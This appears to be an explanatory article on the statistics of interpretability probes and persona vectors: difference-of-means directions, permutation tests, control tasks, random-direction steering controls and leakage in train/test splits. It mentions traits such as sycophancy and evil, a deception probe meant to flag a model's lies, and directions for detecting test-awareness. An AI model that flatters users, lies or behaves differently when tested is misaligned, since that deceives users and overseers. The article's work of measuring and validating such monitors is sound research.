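# Do Probe Directions Show What a Language Model Represents, or How It Was Measured?

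## What is a probe direction, and how could it come from the measurement?

A probe direction is a direction in a neural network's internal activity that researchers use to read off a property of the text the network is processing, such as whether a sentence is true, or of the model's own behavior, such as whether it is flattering the user or playing a character. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside such networks, have found directions for refusal, sentiment, truth and a growing number of character traits, and they commonly conclude that the model represents the property. They may well be right, but the direction depends on the labels they chose, the prompts they wrote and where in the network they looked, as well as on the model.

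### Activations, scores and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it passes a list of numbers through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to the numbers in it. The list at one layer and one token is called an activation. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, so a 200-token reply produces 16,000 activations, each thousands of numbers long. Researchers treat an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list, and the arithmetic is the same as in three dimensions.

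A direction is a list of as many numbers as an activation has, scaled to have length 1 (a unit vector). To score an activation on a direction, we multiply the two lists number by number and add up the products. This sum, called the dot product, measures how far the activation lies along the direction. The dot product of two directions is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite.

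This made-up example, with three numbers per activation, shows how a direction is computed. Two empathetic replies have activations (4, 1, 5) and (6, 3, 3), and two cold replies have (1, 1, 1) and (3, 3, −1). The empathetic average is (5, 2, 4) and the cold average is (2, 2, 0). Subtracting the cold average from the empathetic one gives (3, 0, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives the unit vector (0.6, 0, 0.8), called the difference-of-means direction. Along this direction, the empathetic replies score 6.4 and 6.0, and the cold ones score 1.4 and 1.0. A new reply at (4, 7, 2) scores 4.0, so it counts as empathetic because it is just above 3.7, the midpoint between the two groups. Its large second number doesn't affect the score, because both groups have the same average there.

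A linear probe's direction comes from training instead. The probe is a classifier, which *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes as multiplying the activation by a set of weights and adding a constant. Training adjusts the weights so that the output predicts the label as well as possible. The weights for one label form a list as long as the activation, so they also define a direction, at right angles to the boundary that the probe draws between the classes. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) notes that most probing studies discard these weights and report only accuracy, and then uses the weights as geometric objects. Another common measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and the four replies above give 1.

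Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the direction along which a set of points spreads the most, then the direction at right angles to it that covers the most remaining spread, and so on. These directions are the principal components, and each accounts for a share of the total variance. Researchers name a component by looking at which points lie at its two ends. A different set of points can give different components.

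### From the name of a trait to a persona vector

In 2025 Chen, Arditi and colleagues published an automated method that takes the name and description of a character trait and returns a direction, which they called a persona vector. Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, *Persona vectors* (2025), describes tests in two small open models, mainly on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts). Other groups have since adapted the method. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) describes its version in enough detail to follow step by step, and the figures below come from that paper unless another source is named.

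For each trait, Karny and colleagues had a language model write five pairs of opposing system prompts, the instructions that set a chatbot's behaviour before a conversation begins. For empathy, one prompt in a pair calls for deep understanding and compassion, while the second calls for detachment and treats the other person's emotional state as irrelevant. The experimenter has therefore already chosen detachment as the opposite of empathy. They could reasonably have chosen cruelty, or no instruction at all, and either choice would have changed what is subtracted.

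The next 40 prompts are questions that describe situations in which the trait could show itself, such as a close friend having just lost a job. The choice of setting matters because a direction built on friends in trouble may not have much to do with empathy in other settings, such as a code review.

The model under study (Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct) then answered all 40 questions under all ten system prompts, giving 400 replies. Not every reply follows its prompt, so a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated each one from 0 to 100 for how strongly it expressed the trait. Karny and colleagues kept replies to the positive prompts that scored above 50 and replies to the negative prompts that scored below 50. Whether a reply counts as empathetic therefore depends on one particular judge's rating and on the cut-off. The experimenter picks both, and practice varies. *Persona Matters* (2026) also requires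 a coherence score of at least 50. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which builds a direction for altruism, keeps a pair of replies only if the positive one scores at least 50 and the negative one scores below 50.

Each surviving reply has an activation at every token and every layer. Karny and colleagues averaged over the tokens of each reply, leaving one activation per layer, and then averaged over all the replies in each group. *Persona Matters* computes three versions, from the prompt average, the response average and the last token of the prompt, and uses the response average. Averaging over the response picks up whatever the replies in a group have in common from token to token, including their vocabulary.

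The last step is to subtract the negative average from the positive average, as in the three-number example. This gives one vector per layer, so researchers have to choose a layer. *Persona Matters* uses a layer about halfway up each model because earlier studies had steered behaviour most successfully from the middle. *Persona Vectors in Games* uses layer 20 of 28, where the effects were stable and interpretable. This is a sensible way to find a layer that works, but it means the direction was chosen partly for the results it gave.

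Using the vector also requires choosing which activation to project onto it. Karny and colleagues built the vector from averages over whole replies, but they score a new system prompt by projecting the activation at the prompt's final token.

### From a cast of characters to the Assistant Axis

Each persona vector covers one trait. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) set out to map all the characters a model can play and locate its default helpful manner among them. They ran the procedure on three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

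Lu and colleagues first drew up a list of 275 roles, from gamer and consultant to oracle and hive, with the help of Claude Sonnet 4, which also wrote five system prompts for each role. They used the same 240 questions for every role, intended to draw different answers from different characters (one concerns people who take credit for others' work). Asking every question under each of the five prompts gives 1,200 replies per role. The biggest choice here is which roles to include. No complete list of possible characters exists to sample from, and Lu and colleagues say that their list is probably incomplete and that their prompts elicit the roles imperfectly.

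A judge model sorted the replies into fully in role, partly in role (the model still calls itself an AI but shows some of the character), and not in role. Lu and colleagues kept each role's full and partial replies apart and used a group only if it had at least ten replies. They averaged the activations over all response tokens in each group, usually at the middle layer, to get a role vector. A role can therefore have two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". This produced 377 to 463 role vectors, depending on the model.

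Then they subtracted the mean of all the role vectors from each one, so the choice of roles sets the zero point. In a made-up example, the average role sits at 10 on some dimension and the ghost at 14, so the ghost comes out at +4. If adding spectres and wraiths to the set of roles raised the average to 13, the ghost would come out at +1, even though nothing in the model had changed.

The axes of the map are the principal components from PCA on the centred vectors. Accounting for 70% of the variance among roles took 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical or bohemian characters to evaluators, analysts and consultants. Lu and colleagues inspected where the roles lay and interpreted this component as measuring distance from the default Assistant.

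This component led Lu and colleagues to define a simpler direction, the Assistant Axis. To get the default behaviour, they collected another 1,200 replies to the same questions, under four bland instructions such as "Respond as yourself" and once with no system prompt. The axis is a difference of means, the average activation of these replies minus the average of all the fully-in-role vectors. Its cosine similarity with the first principal component exceeds 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. They recommend the subtraction over the component to anyone repeating the work, because the first component of another model may not line up with the Assistant.

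### The measurement basis

The measurement basis is everything an experimenter fixes before reading a score: the axes, the prompts and texts, the layer, the token positions and the reference point. Some of these choices are easy to see, such as the list of roles, but others are rarely written down. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined directions meant to detect whether a model can tell that it is being tested. Published descriptions of the method left several details open, including which layers count, whether blank tokens are dropped before averaging, whether long prompts are cut and how the prompt file marks the end of a line. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure, all consistent with the published description, and measured how much each factor contributed to the variation in the final score. The version of the procedure accounted for 27.5%, more than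 any other factor and an order of magnitude more than the models whose awareness the score was supposed to compare. The exact percentage will not carry over to other cases, because the models were four sizes of one family, but the effect is large for details that readers of the original studies could not have checked.

A direction can still be useful even if it depends on how it was measured, as a thermometer reading can. The problem is treating a claim about the direction as a claim about the model, which is easy to do because "represents" can mean many things.

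### Four things "represents" can mean

Someone who says that a model represents empathy along a certain direction may be claiming any of the following:

1. A linear rule can recover the label from the activations.
2. The direction tracks the named property, and not a companion that travels with it in the data.
3. The direction is the model's own axis, and not one of many that would do the job equally well.
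4. The model uses the direction in producing its output.

Papers mix claims about how a direction was computed, what the model represents, and what the model uses. Karny and colleagues go from the first to the second in one sentence when they describe their subtraction as capturing the direction along which the model represents the trait. Anthropic describes a persona vector as a pattern of activity that "controls" the trait. This is a claim about use, and it rests on separate experiments in which the researchers added the vector to the model's activations and saw the replies change.

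The three-number example shows that one of these claims can be true while the others are false. The direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) separates the four replies perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, so a linear rule does recover the label. Suppose that the third number in each activation rises with the length of the reply, and that the empathetic replies happened to be longer. The direction then measures mostly length, because it puts its heaviest weight on that number. Even if length plays no part, the first number alone also gives an AUROC of 1, with values of 4 and 6 for the empathetic replies and 1 and 3 for the cold ones. So does the third number alone, with 5 and 3 against 1 and −1. These two directions are perpendicular, and we can't tell from the four replies which of them, if either, the network treats as a unit. If the later layers don't use the third number, most of the original direction has no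 effect on what the model writes, even though its AUROC is still 1.

Real activations behave like this too. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) built directions for risk-taking in nine ways. One used instructions for a card game in which turning over more cards means accepting more risk, and the risky instruction was to flip as many cards as possible. In that game, taking more risk also means picking a bigger number. When the researchers removed the components that the instruction-based directions shared with surface cues of this sort, the directions kept only 32% of their effect on the model's choices (95% interval 18 to 47%). Most of what had looked like the effect of an appetite for risk therefore came from cues that accompany it.

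Different directions can separate the same classes. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models settle conflicts between instructions, applies three standard methods to the same activations: a difference of means, a version of it that corrects for how the activations spread, and a trained probe. All three separated the classes cleanly, but their directions differed widely. The average cosine similarities between pairs of directions, ignoring sign, were 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30. A researcher who ran only one method would have had no reason to suspect that the other two directions existed.

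### Why a high score supports only decodability

Researchers were arguing about this well before persona vectors. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) surveyed work going back to 2015 in which language researchers trained classifiers on network activations to predict grammatical and other linguistic properties. He found that researchers took a good score as a sign of a representation's quality, readability or usability, often without defining those terms. But the score depends on the model, the model's training data, the probe and the probe's training data. The experimenter trains the model, freezes it, and then fits the probe to its activations without using the model's original task. This can reveal a correlation between activations and a property, but it doesn't establish whether the property plays any part in the model's predictions. Belinkov thought that early work had mostly taken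 for granted that it does.

The experiments Belinkov reviews support his view, though their results differ. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which some property had the same value in every example, so knowing it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from those models. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a language model's activations and found that a high probe score did not necessarily mean a large drop in the model's performance. In contrast, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject-verb agreement to nudge a model's activations, and the model improved on sentences designed to test agreement, so some probes do find something the model uses. But probes can also score high when the model makes little or no use of the property, so we cannot tell these cases apart by the score alone.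 Belinkov concludes that, with good controls, a probe can show how easily a property can be extracted, but only intervention can show that the model uses it.

A linear probe can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed two known quantities through a fixed random transformation and into a small network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both quantities almost perfectly, as well as it did from a trained network. The researchers then tried to predict the network's activity from the two quantities. The quantities accounted for about 20% of the variance in the random network, and 99% in a network of 1,024 units trained to report them with a penalty on large weights. The usual probe score was the same for both networks. This was a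 simulation, and the rest of the paper concerns vision models. Its standard is also too strict to apply directly to language models, since nobody expects one character trait to account for most of a model's activity. But in language models too, a rich enough set of features will let a linear rule recover many things that training never put there.

A high score is even less surprising with persona vectors. The two groups of replies follow opposite instructions and use different words, and a judge has removed the ones that failed to differ. Any model that distinguishes words will have activations that separate such groups along some direction. *How Language Models Choose Sides* similarly argues about its own results that a model that produces both outcomes must encode the difference somewhere, so an accurate linear direction is to be expected. It therefore compares its best accuracy, 0.97,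 with a baseline that uses only surface features of the examples, rather than with chance. The improvement was 17 points, so the baseline was about 0.80.

Going beyond decodability requires other tests. Researchers shuffle the labels or draw random directions to see what the same analysis gives when there is nothing to find. They try a direction on new material to see whether it holds beyond the examples that produced it, and they pair each prompt with each trait to see whether the direction follows the prompt or the trait. Comparing many directions in a common space can show whether their similarity, or a dominant axis among them, comes from a shared component or from the choice of traits. When several directions separate the classes equally well, researchers look for evidence that identifies one as the model's. To test whether the model uses a direction, they add or remove it and check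 whether the behaviour changes.

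## Would shuffled labels or random directions give the same result?

In a space with thousands of dimensions, some direction will separate almost any two groups of a few hundred activations, even if we assign the activations to groups at random. So researchers need to know what the same procedure would give if there were nothing to find before they ask what a direction tracks.

### A direction made of noise

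In this made-up example, each activation has 4,096 numbers, as in several models with about eight billion parameters, and every number is independent noise with a variance of 1. We call 150 of the activations "empathetic" and another 150 "cold", although nothing distinguishes them. The two group averages still differ slightly on every dimension. Each difference has a variance of 2/150, and the small differences add up. The squared length of the difference of means is about 4,096 × 2/150, or 54.6, so its length is about 7.4.

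That length is also the gap between the two groups' average scores on the direction. Within each group the scores have a standard deviation of about 1, so a cut-off halfway between the averages misclassifies roughly one example in 10,000. The AUROC on these 300 examples is 1 to several decimal places. On new activations, which weren't used to compute the direction, both groups have the same average score and the AUROC is 0.5. A trained linear probe has the same problem, because with fewer examples than dimensions it can fit any labelling of noise like this.

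Now suppose that the two groups really differ, by 3 on the first dimension. That dimension alone would give an AUROC of 0.98. The difference of means now has a length of about 8.0 (the square root of 9 + 54.6), but the real gap contributes a component of only 3, so its cosine similarity with the true direction is about 0.38, an angle of 68 degrees. This direction still separates the groups on new data, by about 1.1 standard deviations, but its AUROC of 0.79 is much lower than the true direction's. On the original 300 examples its AUROC is 1, the same as with pure noise.

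With a hundred times as many examples, the cosine would rise to 0.97. These figures won't apply exactly to real activations, which vary far more along some directions than others, but persona vectors usually come from a few hundred replies in a space with about this many dimensions.

### The permutation test

Instead of working out what noise would give, we can find out by shuffling the labels. A permutation test goes as follows:

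1. Choose one number to sum up the result, such as the AUROC on new examples, and compute it with the true labels.
2. Shuffle the labels.
3. Rerun every step that uses them, including the choice of layer, and compute the number again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled results, and count b, the number of them at least as good as the true one.
5. Compute p = (1 + b)/(1 + B).

The ones added to the numerator and denominator account for the true labelling, which chance could also have produced. With 999 shuffles, p therefore can't fall below 1/1000, or 0.001.

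The choice in step 1 matters. In the noise example, the AUROC on the original 300 examples doesn't help, because every shuffle also gives 1. The length of the difference of means works better. With shuffled labels it is about 7.4 and rarely differs from that by more than 0.2, so the 8.0 from the real gap stands out.

A probe with a fairly good score can still fail the shuffled-label test. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) applies this test to probes on models of brain recordings. A probe for telling Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia had an AUROC of 0.670. With shuffled diagnoses, the AUROC averaged 0.517, but its standard deviation was 0.106, so p was 0.099. A three-way comparison that added healthy people gave p = 0.0099, or 1/101, the lowest value possible with 100 shuffles.

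The test is too lenient if step 3 leaves anything out. Suppose a researcher tests a direction at each of 32 layers on 50 positive and 50 negative examples, and reports the best layer. If the labels are meaningless, the AUROC at any one layer averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. The best of 32 independent layers would average about 0.62. That looks significant compared with shuffles at a single layer, but shuffles also average 0.62 if the researcher picks the best layer for each one. Neighbouring layers in a real model are similar, so the inflation is smaller but doesn't disappear.

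In *The Granularity Axis*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave models 75 roles at five levels of social scale, from worried parent to World Bank president. Their direction is the average activation for the two highest levels minus the average for the two lowest. In one model, Qwen3-8B, the roles' scores along this direction had a rank correlation of 0.947 with their levels. The correlation was significant when they shuffled the levels and kept the direction fixed, but not when they rebuilt the direction from the shuffled levels each time. Sixty of the 75 roles help to define the direction, and in thousands of dimensions, a direction built by contrasting any 30 roles with any other 30 tends to give the first group higher scores.

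The 0.947 by itself is much weaker evidence than it appears, but their axis has other support. It lines up with the first principal component, which PCA finds without using the levels, and that alignment passed permutation tests. Directions built from seven subject areas also put the levels of an eighth in nearly the right order.

### What should be shuffled?

A permutation test assumes that, if the labels meant nothing, every arrangement in the shuffle would have been as likely as the true one. Statisticians call this exchangeability. Persona experiments can easily violate it, because all the replies under one system prompt get the same label and may also share the prompt's vocabulary and tone.

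Suppose a trait has no effect on some dimension, but each prompt shifts all its replies up or down together, with a standard deviation of 1. Individual replies vary around their prompt's value by the same amount. With five prompts on each side and 40 replies to each prompt, the difference between the two sides has a standard deviation of 0.64, nearly all of it due to which prompts happened to be on which side. Shuffling individual replies spreads each prompt's replies over both sides, so the prompts' shifts largely cancel and the shuffled differences have a standard deviation of only about 0.14. Compared with those shuffled differences, about two-thirds of the original differences would count as significant at the 5% level, even though the trait has no effect. Generating ten times as many replies would raise that to about nine in ten.

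The remedy is to shuffle labels by prompt. Karny and colleagues' version of the persona-vector recipe draws its 400 replies for each trait from five pairs of opposing prompts. Swapping the labels within any of the pairs gives 2⁵, or 32, arrangements, including the true one, so the smallest possible one-sided p is 1/32, or 0.031, however many replies the model writes. Reaching that minimum requires a measure with a sign, such as the change in behaviour in the predicted direction. Swapping all five pairs only reverses the vector, so a measure that ignores sign, such as the vector's length, is the same for both arrangements, and its p can't go below 2/32, or 0.063. Seven pairs would bring the one-sided minimum under 0.01.

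The natural unit to shuffle varies between experiments. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) had models play a game in which the correct responses reverse without warning. In some sessions a model adjusted to the new rule after a single error, and in others it relearned the responses one at a time. Each session was one continuous text of up to 320 trials, so Zeng and Wang computed one value per session and shuffled the labels of whole sessions 10,000 times.

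### Control tasks and selectivity

Shuffling the labels shows whether they matter, but reveals little about how much a probe could learn without the language model. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained small neural networks to predict from a language model's activations whether two countries share a border. Accuracy was 81% to 87%, depending on the language model. When they shuffled the answers, accuracy averaged about 50% over ten repetitions, the same as guessing.

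In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a meaningless task that a probe can learn. Their real task was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe gives each word one of 45 tags, such as plural noun. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same everywhere the word appeared. If "dog" is assigned the tag for a past-tense verb, it has that tag in every sentence. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

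On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network was only 0.1 points better on the real tags but far better at memorising the random ones, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points and raised selectivity to 16.6. With dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, selectivity was only 4.1.

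Selectivity can also reveal a difference between two sets of activations when probes have nearly the same accuracy on both. Hewitt and Liang's linear probes scored 96.3% on an untrained network that took in ELMo's word vectors and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, but selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer. They took this to mean that probes on the trained layer relied less on recognising individual words.

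Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a problem with this reasoning. They compared two ordinary probes with a method that puts the tagging question to the model itself and trains only a numerical prefix placed before the question. Then they repeated everything on a copy of the model, GPT-2, with random weights. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Method | Real tags, trained model | Random tags, trained model | Selectivity | Real tags, untrained model | Random tags, untrained model |
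|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Neural network probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Prompting has the lowest selectivity, which would mean that it learns the most on its own. Results from the untrained model suggest the opposite. On that model, prompting does hardly better than always choosing the most common tag, which would score 12.58%, while both probes do much better. Li and colleagues traced the contradiction to the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can learn a random labelling. If that were true, control accuracy would be about the same for any model, but on the untrained model it fell for all three methods, from 74.48% to 7.66% for prompting. Control accuracy therefore also depends on how easily a method can recover a word's identity from the activations.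 Low selectivity may mean that the probe is good at memorising, or that the model makes words easy to recognise.

Two proposals from 2020 try to avoid this problem. Pimentel and colleagues use control functions, which replace each activation with something simpler, such as the identity of the word, and measure how much information about the property is lost. Voita and Titov measure description length, the number of bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A random labelling takes more bits than a regular one, even if a flexible probe can eventually fit both.

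The untrained model is a useful control because it shows how much a probe can get from the words alone. A model with random weights can't write replies in character, so to test persona vectors this way, researchers would have to feed it replies that the trained model wrote. If empathetic and cold replies also separate in the untrained model's activations, the separation doesn't require anything the trained model learned about empathy.

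### Random and shuffled persona vectors

To test a claim that adding a direction changes what a model writes, the obvious control is to add a different direction of the same length. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, while studying when persona vectors first appear. They built vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from copies of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, saved at different points in its training. These copies can't yet follow instructions, so the prompts describe a character called Alex, put him in a situation and let the model continue. Each trait has five pairs of opposing descriptions and 20 situations. As in other versions of the method, a judge model rates the continuations and removes any that are incoherent or don't show the intended character.

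Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested each vector by adding it to the activations while the model continued 20 new, neutral situations, and measuring the change in the judge's trait rating. They found vectors that worked 0.22% of the way through training. The change in rating could have been a side effect of disturbing a barely trained model, so they ran two controls at the same layer and strength. One was a random direction. For the other, they took the continuations used to compute the real vector, switched each one's label with probability one half, and recomputed the difference of means. They tried three random draws of each control, for all four traits, at five points in training.

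The controls stayed near zero, and the real vectors had 3 to 10 times the effect. For sycophancy, the controls mostly lowered the rating, while the real vector raised it by up to 42.5 points. With three control draws, no single comparison can reach a p-value below 0.25. But the gap is large and recurs across traits and stages of training, so it is very hard to attribute the effect to disturbance alone.

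The shuffled vector is a more demanding control than a random direction because it is computed from real continuations, while a random direction points largely into parts of the space where activations hardly vary. Moskvoretskii and colleagues reason that if the shuffled vector moved the model, any partition of their data would. But they switched labels row by row, so each random half contains some continuations from all ten descriptions, and the shuffle cancels whatever is specific to each description along with the trait. A partition that keeps each description's continuations together might therefore move the model even if the shuffled vector doesn't.

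Switching the labels on whole pairs of descriptions would test this. Five pairs can be labelled in 32 ways, and if the trait is responsible, the true labelling should have the largest effect. Other labellings should still have some effect, because a vector with one of the five pairs reversed keeps three-fifths of the average difference between the two sides. The labels must be switched after the judge's filter is applied, as they were here. Otherwise the filter would remove the continuations that no longer matched their labels, and the difference would return.

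Random directions can have effects too. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model with probe directions and with one random direction. At one of the stronger settings, the random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.58 percentage points compared with no steering (95% interval 1.92 to 11.16). The probe direction moved the outcome by 23.70 points one way and 17.78 the other relative to the random direction, so the finding held up. But a probe direction that moved the outcome by only six points would have looked effective compared with no steering, even though a random direction had an effect of about that size.

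One random draw may also be unrepresentative. *GEMS* (2026), which steers models towards chosen groups of words, put three random vectors through the same six tests as the real ones. The score on each test was the share of 50 cases in which the probability of the target words rose. The random vectors scored between 10% and 76%, averaging about 48%, while the real vectors averaged 77%. A single random draw could therefore have wiped out the apparent difference or exaggerated it.

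### What each shuffle leaves in place

Shuffling tests only whether a direction depends on the information that the shuffle destroys. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, designed their controls around this limit. When a model reasons step by step, copying some of its activations into a run where it must answer immediately makes that answer correct. The researchers trained linear probes to predict which activations have this effect. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.836 over 25 tasks.

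However, activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position. Shuffling all the labels would give an AUROC near 0.5, and the whole improvement would seem to come from the activations' content. Mehrafarin and Konstas instead shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. This keeps each position's success rate but prevents the probe from learning which activations at that position succeed. The probe scored 0.552, so position explains a small part of the original result and leaves 0.284 unexplained.

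Their other control, which follows Hewitt and Liang, gives every activation at a given position the same random label. A probe can learn these labels only by reading the position. The control probe scored 0.615, so position is readable to some extent, but the probe trained on the real labels did far better.

Zeng and Wang needed a different shuffle for each of two claims. They shuffled the labels to test whether a probe could decode the rule in force in their game. They also claimed that the rule has a consistent direction, meaning that activations differ between the two rules in the same way whatever the response and reward. Shuffling the labels is too easy a test of this second claim, because it removes all differences between conditions, consistent or not. So they kept the labels and reordered the dimensions of the activations, using a different order for each condition. This preserves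 the values within each condition and the similarity between its trials, but removes any direction shared by several conditions.

### Why confounds survive label shuffles

Suppose the model's activations track the length of the empathetic and cold replies but contain nothing about empathy. Suppose also that there are 100 replies in each group, and that the empathetic ones are longer, so the mean of one number in the activations differs between the groups by two standard deviations. A direction along that number has an AUROC of 0.92. Shuffled labels give an AUROC that is usually within 0.08 of 0.5, and with 999 shuffles p is 0.001. The test correctly rejects the hypothesis that the labels and the activations are unrelated, because they are related through length. But shuffling breaks the labels' link to length as well as to empathy, so the comparison can't show which one produced the score.

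*Molecules Meet Language* (2026) tested probes for chemical properties in a model of chemical structures. With shuffled labels, the probes explained almost none of the variance in the test data. But the directions for those properties aligned with the directions for known confounds far more closely than random directions did. Correcting for the confounds reduced this overlap, but it stayed above the random level.

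Shuffling whole prompts doesn't solve the problem for persona vectors. In the pair of descriptions that Moskvoretskii and colleagues print for evil, the description of the harmful Alex uses a chessboard metaphor and gives him a voice of "quiet malice", while the description of his kind counterpart is plainer. If all five pairs differ in this way and the continuations pick up the style, then ornate prose accompanies evil in every pair. Switching the labels within a pair then switches the style too, so the true labelling still has the largest effect, even if the vector reflects style rather than evil.

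Shuffling labels within groups, as Mehrafarin and Konstas did with position, can remove a confound if the researcher has thought of that confound and the data allow such a shuffle. We could shuffle the labels only among replies of similar length, provided that each length includes both empathetic and cold replies. If every empathetic reply is longer than every cold one, this shuffle can't separate length from empathy, and we would need new replies in which the two vary independently.

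## Does the direction work on material it was not built from?

Testing a direction on new material can expose confounds that nobody has thought of, because a direction that depends on a confound will do worse on material without it. Even the simplest test of this kind exposes a direction that was fitted to noise. Confounds are harder to detect, because new examples often share them with the old ones.

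For persona vectors, the tests run roughly from easy to hard:

| What is new in the test | Explanation that a good score removes |
|---|---|
| Responses, under the same prompts and questions | The direction fits accidents of particular replies |
| Questions | It depends on the content of particular questions, such as a friend's lost job |
| Instruction wordings | It depends on phrases or a tone that particular system prompts pass on to the replies |
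| Topics | It depends on a subject that happened to go with the trait |
| Datasets | It depends on one dataset's format, source or labelling method |
| Personas | It depends on the character the model was playing when researchers built the direction |

### How a random split leaks

In a made-up experiment, a model answers 30 questions under each of ten system prompts, which form five opposing pairs. This gives 300 replies, and the researcher sets aside a random 60 for testing. Each prompt has 30 replies, so about 24 go into the training set and six into the test set. The chance that any prompt is missing from either set is under 1%. The test set therefore contains new replies, but the prompts and questions that produced them were also used in training.

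Suppose that the trait has no effect on the activations, but each of the ten prompts raises a different number in them by 4. Replies vary on each number with a standard deviation of 1. The difference of means puts positive weight on the five numbers raised by the empathetic prompts and negative weight on the five raised by the cold ones. Its AUROC on the 60 test replies is about 0.96, because the training set included replies to all ten prompts. If we instead build the direction from four pairs of prompts and test it on the fifth, it has almost no weight on the two numbers that the fifth pair raises, and the AUROC is about 0.5.

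Researchers call the problem leakage, and the remedy is a grouped split, which keeps all the replies from a pair of prompts together in either the training set or the test set. To test new wordings and new questions together, we could train on four pairs and 24 questions and test on the fifth pair and the other six questions. That leaves 192 replies for training and 12 for testing, and we discard the 96 that share a prompt or a question with the test set. Rotating through the pairs and the blocks of six questions gives 25 splits and tests every reply once. But there are only five pairs, so if the result differs a lot between them, generating more replies from the same pairs won't settle how well the direction works on new wordings.

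The effect of leakage varies, and the only way to measure it is to run a grouped split. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tests hallucination detectors on a dataset that contains several questions about each person. One detector, a small neural network that reads Llama's activations, had an AUROC of 0.904 with a random split and 0.765 with a grouped split, which kept all the questions about a person together. Another detector on the same model scored 0.917 with the random split and 0.908 with the grouped one. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trains probes to detect errors, and its results with random and grouped splits agreed to within 0.003 on all five of its models.

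Leakage can also lower a score. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), the examples come in nearly identical pairs with opposite labels. A random split often puts one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, so the test example closely resembles a training example with the opposite label. Accuracy at one layer was 0.244 with a random split, well below chance, and 0.56 when pairs stayed together. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) guards against both problems by keeping each sentence template on one side of the split and keeping together sentences that differ only in a word such as "man" or "woman".

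A control on which a probe should fail can reveal leakage between the training and test sets. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) compares two models trained on random portions of unrelated data, where a probe should find little difference. The AUROC was close to 1 because copies of the same activation were in both the training and test sets. Keeping all copies of an activation in the same set removed the leak.

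### Choosing the layer, token and threshold

Researchers also have to choose the layer, the token position, the kind of probe and the threshold without looking at the test set, so they need a third set of examples, usually called a validation set. This set must be grouped the same way as the test set. In the made-up experiment, a random validation set would favour whichever layer carries the strongest traces of the ten prompts. With five pairs, we could use three to build the direction, one to choose the layer and one to test the direction, then repeat the process with the pairs in different roles.

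Thresholds are especially fragile. *Did you lie?* (2026) re-implemented a deception probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had published in 2025, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of honest replies. The 2025 paper describes averaging each reply's token scores before setting the threshold, but the released code takes the 99th percentile of the individual token scores. The replication matched the published performance only when it followed the code. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that small changes, such as the choice of layer, could greatly change the share of lies the probe catches.

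### New datasets

A dataset's official test split may have the same quirks as its training split. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 datasets to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.997 on the official test splits, but 0.912 when he tested on each dataset in turn after training on the others. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe could label those prompts correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from.

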